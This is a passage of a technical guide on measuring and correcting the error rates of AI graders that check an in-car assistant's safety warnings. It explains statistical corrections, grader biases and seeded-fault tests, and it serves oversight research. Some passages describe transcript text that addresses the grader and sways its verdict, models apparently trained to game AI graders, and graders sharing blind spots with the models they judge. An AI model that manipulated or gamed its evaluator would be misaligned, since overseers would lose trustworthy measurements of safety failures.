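The carmaker can use a less laborious method if engineers already read every flagged transcript. They sort the 576 flags into 180 true omissions and 396 false alarms, which takes 29 hours. The calculation then doesn't need specificity, because the engineers have counted the false alarms. Dividing the 180 confirmed omissions by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of 200, or 1.0%, with a margin of only 0.16 points. Sensitivity is still uncertain, so the number of missed omissions could be anywhere between about 10 and 40.

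### Whether the grader is worth using

Experts could also label a random sample and report the failure rate in it, without any grader. Lee and colleagues compare this with spending the same number of labels on the Rogan–Gladen correction and running the grader on unlimited transcripts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their result gives the failure rates at which the corrected grader is more precise:

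| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rates at which the corrected grader is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 98% | 2.2% to 97.8% |
| 99% | 1.0% to 99.0% |

The grader has the greatest advantage over direct labelling when about half the outputs are faulty. When faults are rare, it has to be extremely accurate, because even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The example grader would beat direct labelling only if about 3% or more of the outputs were faulty. At 1%, experts could estimate the fault rate to within half a percentage point by labelling about 1,500 random transcripts, whereas correcting the grader's estimate to the same margin would require 5,400 labelled sound answers.

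Lee and colleagues checked their method in simulations of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. They varied the true accuracy from 0 to 100% in 21 steps and ran 10,000 simulated studies at each, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few of the accuracies tested. The adjusted intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every step.

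The next test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. For each of six models, GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of answers, and the correction used a random 10% of the human votes to estimate how often the model won in the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. Its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

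None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. A newer model might be accurate enough on Chatbot Arena too, but rare faults would still be difficult even for better models, because the required accuracy keeps rising as the fault gets rarer.

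The correction also works for rubrics with more than two grades, but it needs more labels. With six grades, there are 30 error rates to estimate. Lee and colleagues also simulated a grader that avoided extreme scores on 1,000 conference papers. It put an average of 312 papers in "weak accept" when 250 belonged there. Correction with 200 labels lowered that average to 265, but the standard error grew from about 2 papers to 12.

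### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) in 2023. It combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). For a grader, PPI estimates the average difference between the grader's verdicts and human labels, then subtracts it from the raw rate. It does not separate misses from false alarms.

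Suppose experts label 300 transcripts drawn at random from the run and find 3 omissions. The grader flags those 3 transcripts, plus 6 whose answers are sound. Its rate on the sample is therefore 3%, two percentage points above the experts' 1%. The carmaker subtracts those two points from the grader's overall rate of 2.88% and reports 0.88%.

Plain PPI trusts every flag equally, even though most flags in the example are wrong. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction, λ, of the difference between the grader's rate on the unlabelled transcripts and its rate on the labelled ones:

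π = (human rate in the sample) + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

The best λ here is about 0.31, close to the share of the grader's flags that are correct. The estimate becomes 1.0% + 0.31 × (2.88% − 3.0%), or 0.96%. If the grader were useless, the best λ would be zero and the method would use only the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of these methods. They prove that, for large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen if the labelled items are a random sample, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins for the example with 300 random labels:

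| Method | Margin, in points | What must be the same in the labelled and unlabelled sets |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.1 | The failure rate |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Plain PPI | 1.6 | The average gap between verdicts and labels |
| Tuned PPI | 1.0 | Both the failure rate and the grader's error rates |

The margins are rough because 300 random transcripts contain only about three omissions. Still, the grader's 20,000 verdicts improve very slightly on the human labels, and only with the tuned method.

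The assumptions in the last column matter more than the margins. The carmaker's reference set is enriched with omissions rather than sampled at random. The grader flags 94 transcripts in it and the experts find 100, so the grader appears to undercount by two percentage points. Plain PPI would add those two points to the raw 2.88% and report 4.9%, nearly five times the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 1.0% from the same labels because it uses the grader's error rates separately, and these rates don't depend directly on how many omissions the set contains.

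Lee and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation. They held the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, so they recommend it. Chen and colleagues find PPI better in their own simulations, but their labels are a random sample, so the two results do not conflict. A carmaker with an enriched reference set should use Rogan–Gladen, and one that can label a random sample of each run should use tuned PPI.

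The choice between Rogan–Gladen and PPI also affects how much labelling is needed to test several versions of an assistant. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, error rates measured once for Rogan–Gladen can in principle be reused for other graded models, provided the grader behaves the same way on them. PPI would need a separate labelled sample for each version, because the average gap changes with the failure rate.

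The standard formulas also don't apply if the experts use earlier results to choose which transcript to label next, for instance by concentrating on topics where they have just found omissions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most PPI methods for evaluating AI do not allow this, although some recent extensions do.

PPI is of limited use to an engineer who wants to know about misses, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out in the average gap. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on the labelled items, a net bias of only 4 percentage points.

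### What evaluation reports state

Published studies report grader error very differently. The reviewing study reports that its grader recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Readers can use these counts to calculate an exact confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.94 for the sensitivity of 0.871. The recommendation study reports both kinds of error and discloses that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards that verdict.

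Other statistics are harder to use for this purpose. A RAND report compares automated grading methods by *normalised mean absolute error*, the average size of the scoring errors relative to the scale. Using a single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and in several cases the grader matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. These figures are useful for choosing a grading method, but an average error size doesn't show whether the grader was too lenient or too strict, so nobody can use it to correct a failure rate or estimate the number of missed faults.

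When the flag rate is very low, a reader needs to know the grader's specificity to several decimal places. Anthropic's classifier for lies about a model's own work flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would produce that many flags even if the model never lied. By the rule of three, about 1,700 labelled honest episodes with no false alarms would rule this out. Reading all the flagged episodes would also show whether they were false alarms, and would take less work if there are only a few hundred.

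A usable statement for the example grader could be short: "The grader flagged 576 of 20,000 transcripts. In a separate test, it caught 90 of 100 omissions (95% interval 82% to 95%) and passed 196 of 200 sound answers (95% to 99%). The corrected omission rate is 1.0% (0 to 2.9%)." The carmaker should also state how many different warnings the 100 omissions cover and how it chose the transcripts.

### What official guidance asks for

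On January 30, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. The guide is voluntary and is written mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Public comments closed on March 31.

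*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute announced the guide in July as the network's first.

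Under the guide, evaluators should check a grader's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. They may also use several graders or rubrics, calculate agreement between raters, or apply techniques such as PPI. They should report results with standard errors or intervals, and log the grader's verdicts with the model version, provider and settings. If an engineer later finds an omission that the grader missed, they can then look up which version passed it.

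The guide doesn't set a sample size or ask evaluators to publish misses and false alarms separately. It does call for a *representative* sample, but when faults are rare, such a sample contains too few of them to estimate the grader's sensitivity precisely. A typical 300 transcripts from the run would include three omissions, and even if the grader caught all three, the exact interval for its sensitivity would start at 29%. The carmaker therefore needs its enriched set as well.

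NIST has also published a report, AI 800-3, on estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores with *generalized linear mixed models*, a kind of regression that can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. The benchmarks have fixed answers, though, so the results don't address the extra error that a grader introduces when it judges free text.

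Much safety testing also falls outside the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide focuses on what models can do, and leaves out red-team tests and *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. How often an in-car assistant omits a warning is arguably a question of propensity, so a carmaker could adopt the guide's advice on graders but couldn't cite the guide as a standard written for its case.

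## Analysing the grader's mistakes and its response to abnormal inputs

The 10 omissions that the example grader missed could be a random tenth of the 100, or they could all be answers in which the assistant gave the wrong warning. In the second case, the grader would fail nearly every time the assistant gave a wrong warning, and you couldn't tell from the sensitivity of 90%. This is why tool validation under ISO 26262 requires an analysis of malfunctions and anomalous conditions as well as test results.

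### Listing potential failures before testing

Engineers can list the ways a tool might fail before they run it. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch (2012) describe two strategies for doing this in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, which they tried on the entire development tool chain of an automotive supplier. Both strategies produce *potential failures*, which are general descriptions such as "file content corrupted", rather than concrete failures, such as one version of a compression program damaging files above 4 GB.

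The *function-based* strategy breaks a tool into functions, lists the typical errors of each and traces their effects on the output. A compression program, for instance, goes through a list of files and might lose one or add one that doesn't belong. The example grader's functions would include looking up the relevant warnings, putting the transcript into the prompt, comparing the transcript with the warnings and extracting a verdict from the reply. The strategy works well for the ordinary code around the language model, but the comparison happens inside the model, where engineers can't easily separate one function from another. Wildmoser and colleagues advise engineers who don't know a tool's internals to assume that any internal error could corrupt every output, including the log files.

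In the *artefact-based* strategy, engineers divide the output into parts and combine each part with guide words such as "too many", "too few" or "wrong", a technique borrowed from hazard analysis. In the supplier's project, the function-based strategy took much more effort and produced many overlapping descriptions, while the artefact-based one gave about the right level of detail. The list of functions is still useful for planning the tests of a tool that needs qualification.

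The example grader's output is a single verdict, so the guide words yield little beyond "wrong verdict" and "no verdict". But a failure description can also name the input that triggers the failure. The carmaker can therefore apply the guide words to the warning in the assistant's answer:

| Guide word | What the answer contains | Potential failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | No warning | The grader passes the answer |
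| Wrong | A warning about a different fault, such as a dirty camera instead of a sensor obstructed by rain | The grader passes the answer because it contains a warning |
| Too weak | "Take extra care in the rain" | The grader accepts general advice as the warning |
| Too late | The full warning, after steps that are unsafe without it | The grader passes the answer because the text is there |
| Too few | One of two warnings that apply | The grader stops looking after the first |
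| Different wording | The full warning, paraphrased | The grader flags a sound answer |

Several rows raise questions about the rubric. A driver who hears the warning after switching on the cruise control has still received it, so someone has to decide whether a late warning counts as an omission, preferably before the experts start labelling. The reference set also needs enough examples of the cases in these rows. If only 3 of its 100 omissions are late warnings, a grader that passes every late warning can still score 97% on omissions.

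### Reading every disagreement

After the test, engineers and experts should read all 14 transcripts on which the grader and the labels disagree, and decide whether the grader, the label or the rubric was at fault. In the recheck described earlier, five of the 14 turned out to be errors by the experts. The other nine might divide up like this:

| Cause | Disagreements | Consequence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
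| Wrong label | 3 apparent misses, 2 apparent false alarms | The measured error rates are wrong | Correct the labels, keep the originals, and recheck some agreed cases |
| The rubric doesn't define a weakened warning | 3 misses | The driver doesn't learn what could go wrong | Define the minimum content of a warning |
| The grader accepts a warning about another fault | 2 misses | The driver hears nothing about the actual danger | Make the grader quote the warning, and compare the quote with the manual |
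| The grader ignores the order of the answer | 2 misses | The driver may act before hearing the warning | Ask about the order in a separate question |
| The grader rejects a paraphrase | 2 false alarms | An engineer loses a few minutes | None needed while engineers read every flag |

A measure can prevent a failure or detect it afterwards. If several measures apply to one failure, Wildmoser and colleagues count only the most effective. The grader's rating still depends on the failure that is hardest to catch, so good measures for four groups of failures don't compensate for a fifth group whose failures nobody would notice. The grader also needs retesting on fresh transcripts after any change to the prompt or rubric.

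Grouping a grader's errors is worthwhile because they tend to cluster. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a grader with a human annotator on 521 fields of AI-generated reference entries. Two patterns accounted for 66 of the 102 disagreements, one of them involving preprints that also had a published version. The grader was mostly too strict, and replacing its labels with the human ones changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. That small change is reassuring for a benchmark score, but a safety engineer would still want to know which individual errors the grader had missed.

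The clusters of errors depend on the model behind the grader. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of chatbot memory, a linguist sorted 77 errors by one grader and 96 by another. The grader POLLUX tended to score answers too low, while DeepSeek-R1 more often failed to recognise that two answers meant the same thing. A carmaker that replaces the model behind its grader therefore needs a new analysis, even if the overall error rate stays the same.

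The grader's explanation can show whether it missed a fault or identified it and passed the answer anyway. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a grader of students' mathematics named the key mistake in two of the cases examined and still gave too many points. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reviewed 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts on medical AI agents. In nine, the grader noted that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record. Giving the grader more evidence wouldn't fix this kind of error. The carmaker could instead ask the grader only whether each warning is present and complete, and use ordinary code to turn the answers into a verdict.

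When several graders contradict a label in the same way, the cause may be the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes errors that every model made, and suggests that the models had applied the criterion as written while the human label departed from it. But agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), the graders shared about two-thirds of their errors.

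### Seeding known faults

The misses include only two late warnings, too few for the carmaker to estimate how often the grader passes late warnings. A *seeded-fault test* produces more cases by inserting a known fault into a correct output, so the right verdict is certain. Software engineers have tested their test suites this way since the 1970s and call it mutation testing.

Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, needed a grader for simulated software tools, such as a program that calculates statistics between two dates. The grader reads the tool's specification, a call to the tool and the simulated response, and decides whether the response is correct. They built three kinds of faulty case:

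- The call breaks the tool's basic format, and the simulator mishandles it.
- The call has the right format but violates a documented rule, for example because the start date is later than the end date, and the simulator mishandles it.
- The call is correct, but the response is wrong.

Three matching kinds of test had correct responses. The grader made 3 errors on 200 such tests, which people had checked by hand, and 15 on 498 responses that a program could verify, though Castellani and colleagues consider the grader merely too strict in 9 of those 15. Overall, it was right in 680 of 698 cases (97%).

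They also report a false positive rate of 0%. Since the grader wrongly rejected some valid responses, "false positive" here seems to mean accepting a faulty response, which is called a miss for the example grader. Each tool had two or three tests for every kind of fault and one for every kind of correct response. If the 200 tests had that mix, 133 to 150 of them were faulty, and by the rule of three the true miss rate could still be about 2%. The miss rate may also be higher for other kinds of fault, because the developers refined the grader on handmade examples until it caught each type.

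A grader can flag many seeded faults without being able to tell faulty runs from clean ones. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated customer-service agent, such as a refund issued without checking eligibility. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A grader that saw only the customer's request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. A smaller model flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs and all 100 clean ones, and still had an F1 score of 0.85.

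Mohammadi therefore recommends *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty versions flagged minus the share of their clean originals flagged. This difference was zero when the grader received only the reply. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of those four types and no clean runs.

The wording of a seeded fault can matter as much as its type. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The grader that checked every step caught one promise all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A carmaker that weakened every warning with the same sentence would mainly learn how its grader handles that sentence.

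In Ghafouri's medical study, detection varied widely by type of fault. The study tested six graders on 416 faults of eight types, seeded into records of AI agents working with patient files. With the full record, average discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 for misreported values. The medically trained grader MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five graders missed none. A simple rule-based checker found every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong codes, which the language models usually caught. Together, the checker and a majority of the models detected 97% of the faults. For the carmaker, a program that searches the answer for key terms from the warning might complement the grader in a similar way.

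Omissions are particularly hard for graders to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 faulty medical notes with their correct versions. Eight grader designs scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the grader first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the two methods that did this still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 6%.

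The example grader has an easier task because it is given a short list of warnings to look for in a short answer. The result is still a good reason to ask about each warning separately instead of asking whether anything is missing. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about grading item by item. It suggests considering this approach for smaller models or long lists of criteria, and comparing it with a single rubric first.

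Seeding an omission takes care. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but their checks confirmed only 71 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If the carmaker deletes a warning from an answer that repeats it two sentences later, the answer is still sound and the grader is right to pass it. Someone therefore has to read every altered transcript to check that the warning is really gone.

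Seeded faults also differ from a system's own faults. When Mohammadi let a real model act as the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking grader caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 seeded early stops. The carmaker can use seeded faults to find which kinds of omission its grader misses, but it should measure overall sensitivity on the assistant's own omissions.

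RAND has released a program that generates such tests, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). It rewrites outputs either to change the correct verdict or to leave it the same. In one experiment it edited 16 records of AI agents so that they violated a rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, and three other graders missed 2 each. The exact confidence intervals for the miss rates are 11% to 59% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2% to 38% for each of the others, so the test is too small to rank the graders. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before use, partly because the model that wrote the violations had safety restrictions.

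### Order, length and style

Some of a grader's errors have nothing to do with the content of an answer. *Order bias* (or position bias) is a grader's tendency, when comparing two answers, to favour one because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 models each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose the first answer half of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away.

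Swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias, and a developer can record a tie whenever the verdict changes. Repeating the test doesn't reveal it. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased models, yet both scored above 0.95 for consistency between repeated runs.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. This result may differ from Norman and colleagues' because Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which a grader can easily call a tie, while Norman and colleagues used real pairs that differed in content.

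The two studies also disagree about *length bias*. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length, below 0.011 for every model. Soumik lengthened answers to nearly three times their size without adding substance. At the extremes, Llama 3.3 preferred the long version 44 percentage points more often than the short one, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred it 12 points less often. Soumik's test isolates length better, because real answers of different lengths usually differ in other ways too.

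*Style bias* was the largest bias in Soumik's study. When the content was the same, four of the five models preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose by 40 to 76 points, while GPT-4o preferred them by only 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

The example grader judges one answer at a time, so it can't favour the first of two, but it could still be lenient towards a long or neatly formatted answer. To test this, the carmaker can reformat or lengthen answers without changing their content and count how many verdicts differ from those on the originals. Dev and colleagues report that graders of student essays gave the expected score to only 35% to 53% of essays with altered spacing or indentation. But the graders also gave the expected score to only 38% of unaltered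 duplicates, so most of those errors probably had nothing to do with layout.

### Abnormal inputs and outputs

Many abnormal conditions for a grader arise in the text that goes in or comes out. Wildmoser recommends testing a tool with extremely large and small inputs and with special values, and a grader has equivalents of all of these. The carmaker should specify the right reaction to each condition in advance:

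| Condition | Dangerous reaction | Specified reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated transcript | The grader judges only the part it received | Withhold the verdict |
| Overlong transcript | The grader overlooks the relevant exchange | Split the transcript or send it to a person |
| Missing warning text | The grader guesses what the manual contains | Withhold the verdict |
| Empty answer | The grader passes it because it contains no bad advice | Report a failure of the assistant |
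| Malformed verdict | The software substitutes a default | Retry once, then send it to a person |
| Refusal to grade | The transcript disappears from the totals | Count it separately and send it to a person |
| Text that addresses the grader | The verdict follows that text | Leave the verdict unchanged and mark the transcript for review |

Ordinary code can detect most of these conditions before or after it calls the model, which is safer than relying on the model to detect them. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter grader was given programs that were empty or not valid Python, and it approved 48% of those written by one model and 59% of those written by another. A standard syntax check would have rejected them all. The study's software also gave a score of 0 whenever the network failed, which made a lost connection look like a bad answer.

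Graders without the necessary reference material can still return confident verdicts. In the medical study, graders flagged 56% of the correct runs when they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, compared with 6% to 8% when they saw the full record. If the lookup in the car manual fails for some transcripts, the grader might raise many false alarms or pass all of those transcripts.

Errors can also occur when software reads the grader's verdict. The software in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched the grader's reply for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The researchers noticed because they had already read wrong answers in the transcripts. Checking whether the totals are plausible is quick, and the carmaker should do it before calculating any error rate.

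The rate of malformed verdicts has varied widely in published studies. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) reports that graders gave unreadable verdicts on 30% to 50% of the answers from some versions of a drug-information system. Which version came out best depended on whether the researchers dropped these cases or counted them as failures. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), fewer than 0.01% of 486,620 grading calls departed from the required format. A reply can also be correctly formatted but empty, which *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes as harder to notice than a malformed one.

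Suppose 1% of the verdicts in the run of 20,000 transcripts are malformed. Reading those 200 transcripts takes 10 hours. If the software counts them as passes instead, about two omissions go unnoticed, assuming the malformed verdicts are unrelated to the omissions. They may well be related, since a long and confusing conversation could make the assistant omit a warning and also make the grader's reply break off.

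Refusals need a separate count because they are not judgements. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether graders stay consistent when developers reword the prompt, points out that if refusals counted as a verdict, a grader that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. It also reports how often a grader refuses one wording and accepts an equivalent one. A carmaker's grader might refuse to grade conversations about disabling a safety system, where a missing warning could be especially dangerous.

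A language model receives its instructions and the transcript in the same form, so text in the transcript that addresses the grader can influence the verdict as though it were part of the rubric. Such text might come from the driver, the assistant or a document that the assistant quotes, and it may be unintentional. The carmaker can compare verdicts on transcripts that are identical except for such text, and treat any change as a malfunction. A fixed set of tests covers only the wording that somebody thought of, so the grader also needs separate security testing if anyone has a motive to manipulate the verdicts.

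## Checking whether the error rates hold for new models and tasks

The carmaker measured its grader's error rates on one version of the assistant, with one set of manuals. Within a few months it may have a newer assistant, a car with a different manual, or a newer language model behind the grader. Reusing the old rates would save the time needed to label another 300 transcripts after every change, but whether that is safe depends on what has changed.

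### What the correction assumes

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader flags the same share of omissions, and the same share of sound answers, in the new transcripts as in the reference set. This is called the *invariance assumption*. The correction does not assume anything about how common omissions are. Lee and colleagues justify the invariance assumption by noting that developers normally use the same grader and prompt on both sets, but an unchanged grader can still make different errors on different transcripts.

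The table applies the correction, with the old sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%, to four runs:

| What has changed | True omission rate | Share flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Omissions are more common | 5.0% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Specificity has fallen to 95% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Sensitivity has fallen to 60% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 3.3% |

The correction copes with a change in prevalence. When specificity falls, the extra false alarms look like extra omissions, and the carmaker reports more than four times the true rate. When sensitivity falls, it reports a third fewer omissions than there are. If Se′ and Sp′ are the new error rates and π is the true omission rate, the mistake is:

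corrected rate − true rate = [π(Se′ − Se) + (1 − π)(Sp − Sp′)] / J

Here J is still Se + Sp − 1, or 0.88. When omissions are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so each percentage point of lost specificity adds about 1.1 points to the reported rate. Lost sensitivity has a smaller effect because it is multiplied by π. At a true rate of 1%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% lowers the reported rate only from 1.0% to 0.7%, but it raises the number of missed omissions in 20,000 transcripts from 20 to 80.

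The two mistakes can also cancel out. If 5% of answers omit a warning, and the grader's sensitivity has fallen to 60% and its specificity to 96.4%, the corrected rate is still 5.0%, even though the grader would miss 400 of 1,000 omissions instead of 100.

Engineers who read every flag will notice a drop in specificity, because in the 1% run they would find 990 false alarms instead of 396. Reading the flags won't alert them to a drop in sensitivity. With a true omission rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 60%, the grader flags about 516 of the 20,000 transcripts. It would flag about 517 if its sensitivity were still 90% and the assistant's omission rate had fallen to 0.67%. The carmaker can't tell a worse grader from a better assistant without labelling some of the transcripts that the grader passed.

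Some other estimators fail even when only prevalence changes. The *conditional calibration estimator*, which Lee and colleagues describe, assumes that a flag is as likely to be right in the new run as in the reference set. In the example reference set, 96% of the flagged transcripts and 4.9% of the passed ones contained an omission. If the carmaker applied those shares to a run with 576 flags and 19,424 passes, it would estimate 1,494 omissions, or 7.5% of transcripts, when there are only 200.

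### How an unchanged grader's error rates can shift

A sensitivity of 90% is an average over different kinds of omission. Suppose that 80 of the 100 omissions in the reference set contained no warning at all and the grader flagged 78 of them, while the other 20 contained a weakened or wrong warning and the grader flagged 12. If only 30% of the next assistant version's omissions contain no warning at all, the grader's sensitivity falls to 71%, even though its detection rate for each kind hasn't changed.

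Developers can cause such a shift themselves if they use the grader to improve the assistant. Suppose the old version made 200 omissions in 20,000 conversations and the grader caught 180, a sensitivity of 90%. The developers study those 180 and eliminate the causes of 150. The 20 that the grader missed remain because the developers don't know about them. The new version makes 50 omissions, and the grader catches 30, a sensitivity of 60%. The assistant is much safer, but dividing the 30 confirmed omissions by the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 33 omissions instead of 50.

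Training against AI graders could have a similar effect on general-purpose models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, the faults that remain in such a model would tend to be ones that graders don't detect.

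Lee and colleagues also discuss a weaker version of the assumption, in which the grader's behaviour may depend on features such as an answer's length or style. The carmaker knows the length of every answer, so it could measure error rates separately for short and long answers, then weight them by the new version's mix of lengths. It can't do the same for kinds of omission, because nobody knows which kinds are in the transcripts that the grader passed.

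### Evidence on new graded models

The simulations by Lee and colleagues can't test the invariance assumption, because they fix the grader's error rates. Their experiment on Chatbot Arena doesn't test it either, because they corrected each model's results using labelled votes for that model.

One result from Lee and colleagues suggests that a grader's error rates differ between the models it grades. They found that raw verdicts could rank the Chatbot Arena models differently from the human votes, and that correcting each model's score with labels for that model improved the ranking. If a grader had the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, its raw scores would rank the models correctly, apart from sampling noise, because the raw rate rises with the true rate. Noise may explain part of the result, since some of the models were close.

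In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether error rates transfer. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all the feedback, including its own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those took about 200 hours. The share of invalid feedback ranged from 4.6% for Claude Opus 3 to 13.5% for GPT-4.

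The graders were very lenient, a tendency Jain and colleagues call *agreeableness bias*. With invalid feedback as the positive class, most graders had a specificity above 96% but a sensitivity below 25%. More than a quarter of the invalid items were flagged by none of the 14 graders. With a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 25%, J is only 0.21, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would multiply any error in the flag rate by almost five.

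Jain and colleagues then tried to estimate each model's failure rate without labelling its feedback. For each pair of graded model and grader, they predicted the share of "valid" verdicts from the model's failure rate and the grader's two error rates, as in the Rogan–Gladen derivation. They fitted 14 failure rates and 28 error rates to the 196 observed shares, with a penalty that kept the fit close to the human labels where these existed. The method requires each grader to have the same error rates on every graded model, which they call "a strong assumption".

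To check it, they fitted the method with labels for some of the six models and compared its estimates for the others with the human labels:

- With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. The verdicts of 14 lenient graders look much like those of 14 accurate graders judging better feedback, so the method needs some human labels to tell these apart.
- With one labelled model, the method did about as well as the best voting rule, which rejected an item if at least 4 of the 14 graders did. That rule's largest error over the six models was 2.8 points.
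- With five labelled models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but part of the improvement comes from testing on fewer models. When five models are used for fitting, only one is left to test, and the largest error over one model tends to be smaller than the largest over several. Jain and colleagues also searched for the best penalty weights. If they used all six labelled models in that search, the held-out results are somewhat optimistic.

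An error of 1.2 points is small when failure rates are between 5% and 14%, but it is larger than the carmaker's omission rate of 1%. An accurate failure rate doesn't prove that each grader's sensitivity stayed the same, since shifts in different graders can offset each other. The study covered only one task, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a grader's ability to spot invalid feedback might depend on the type of error or the model that wrote it.

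### Graders that resemble the graded model

Error rates may depend on how closely the grader and the graded model are related. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did. For Claude-v1 the difference was about 25%, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers considered their data too limited to establish a self-preference bias.

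Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in ability. They measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap, and found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. A carmaker that switches its assistant to a model from the same family as its grader should therefore not assume that the grader's earlier sensitivity still holds, because if both models tend to overlook the same warning, the assistant will omit it and the grader will pass the answer.

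A grader also becomes less useful as the graded model improves. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the required number of human labels by more than half.

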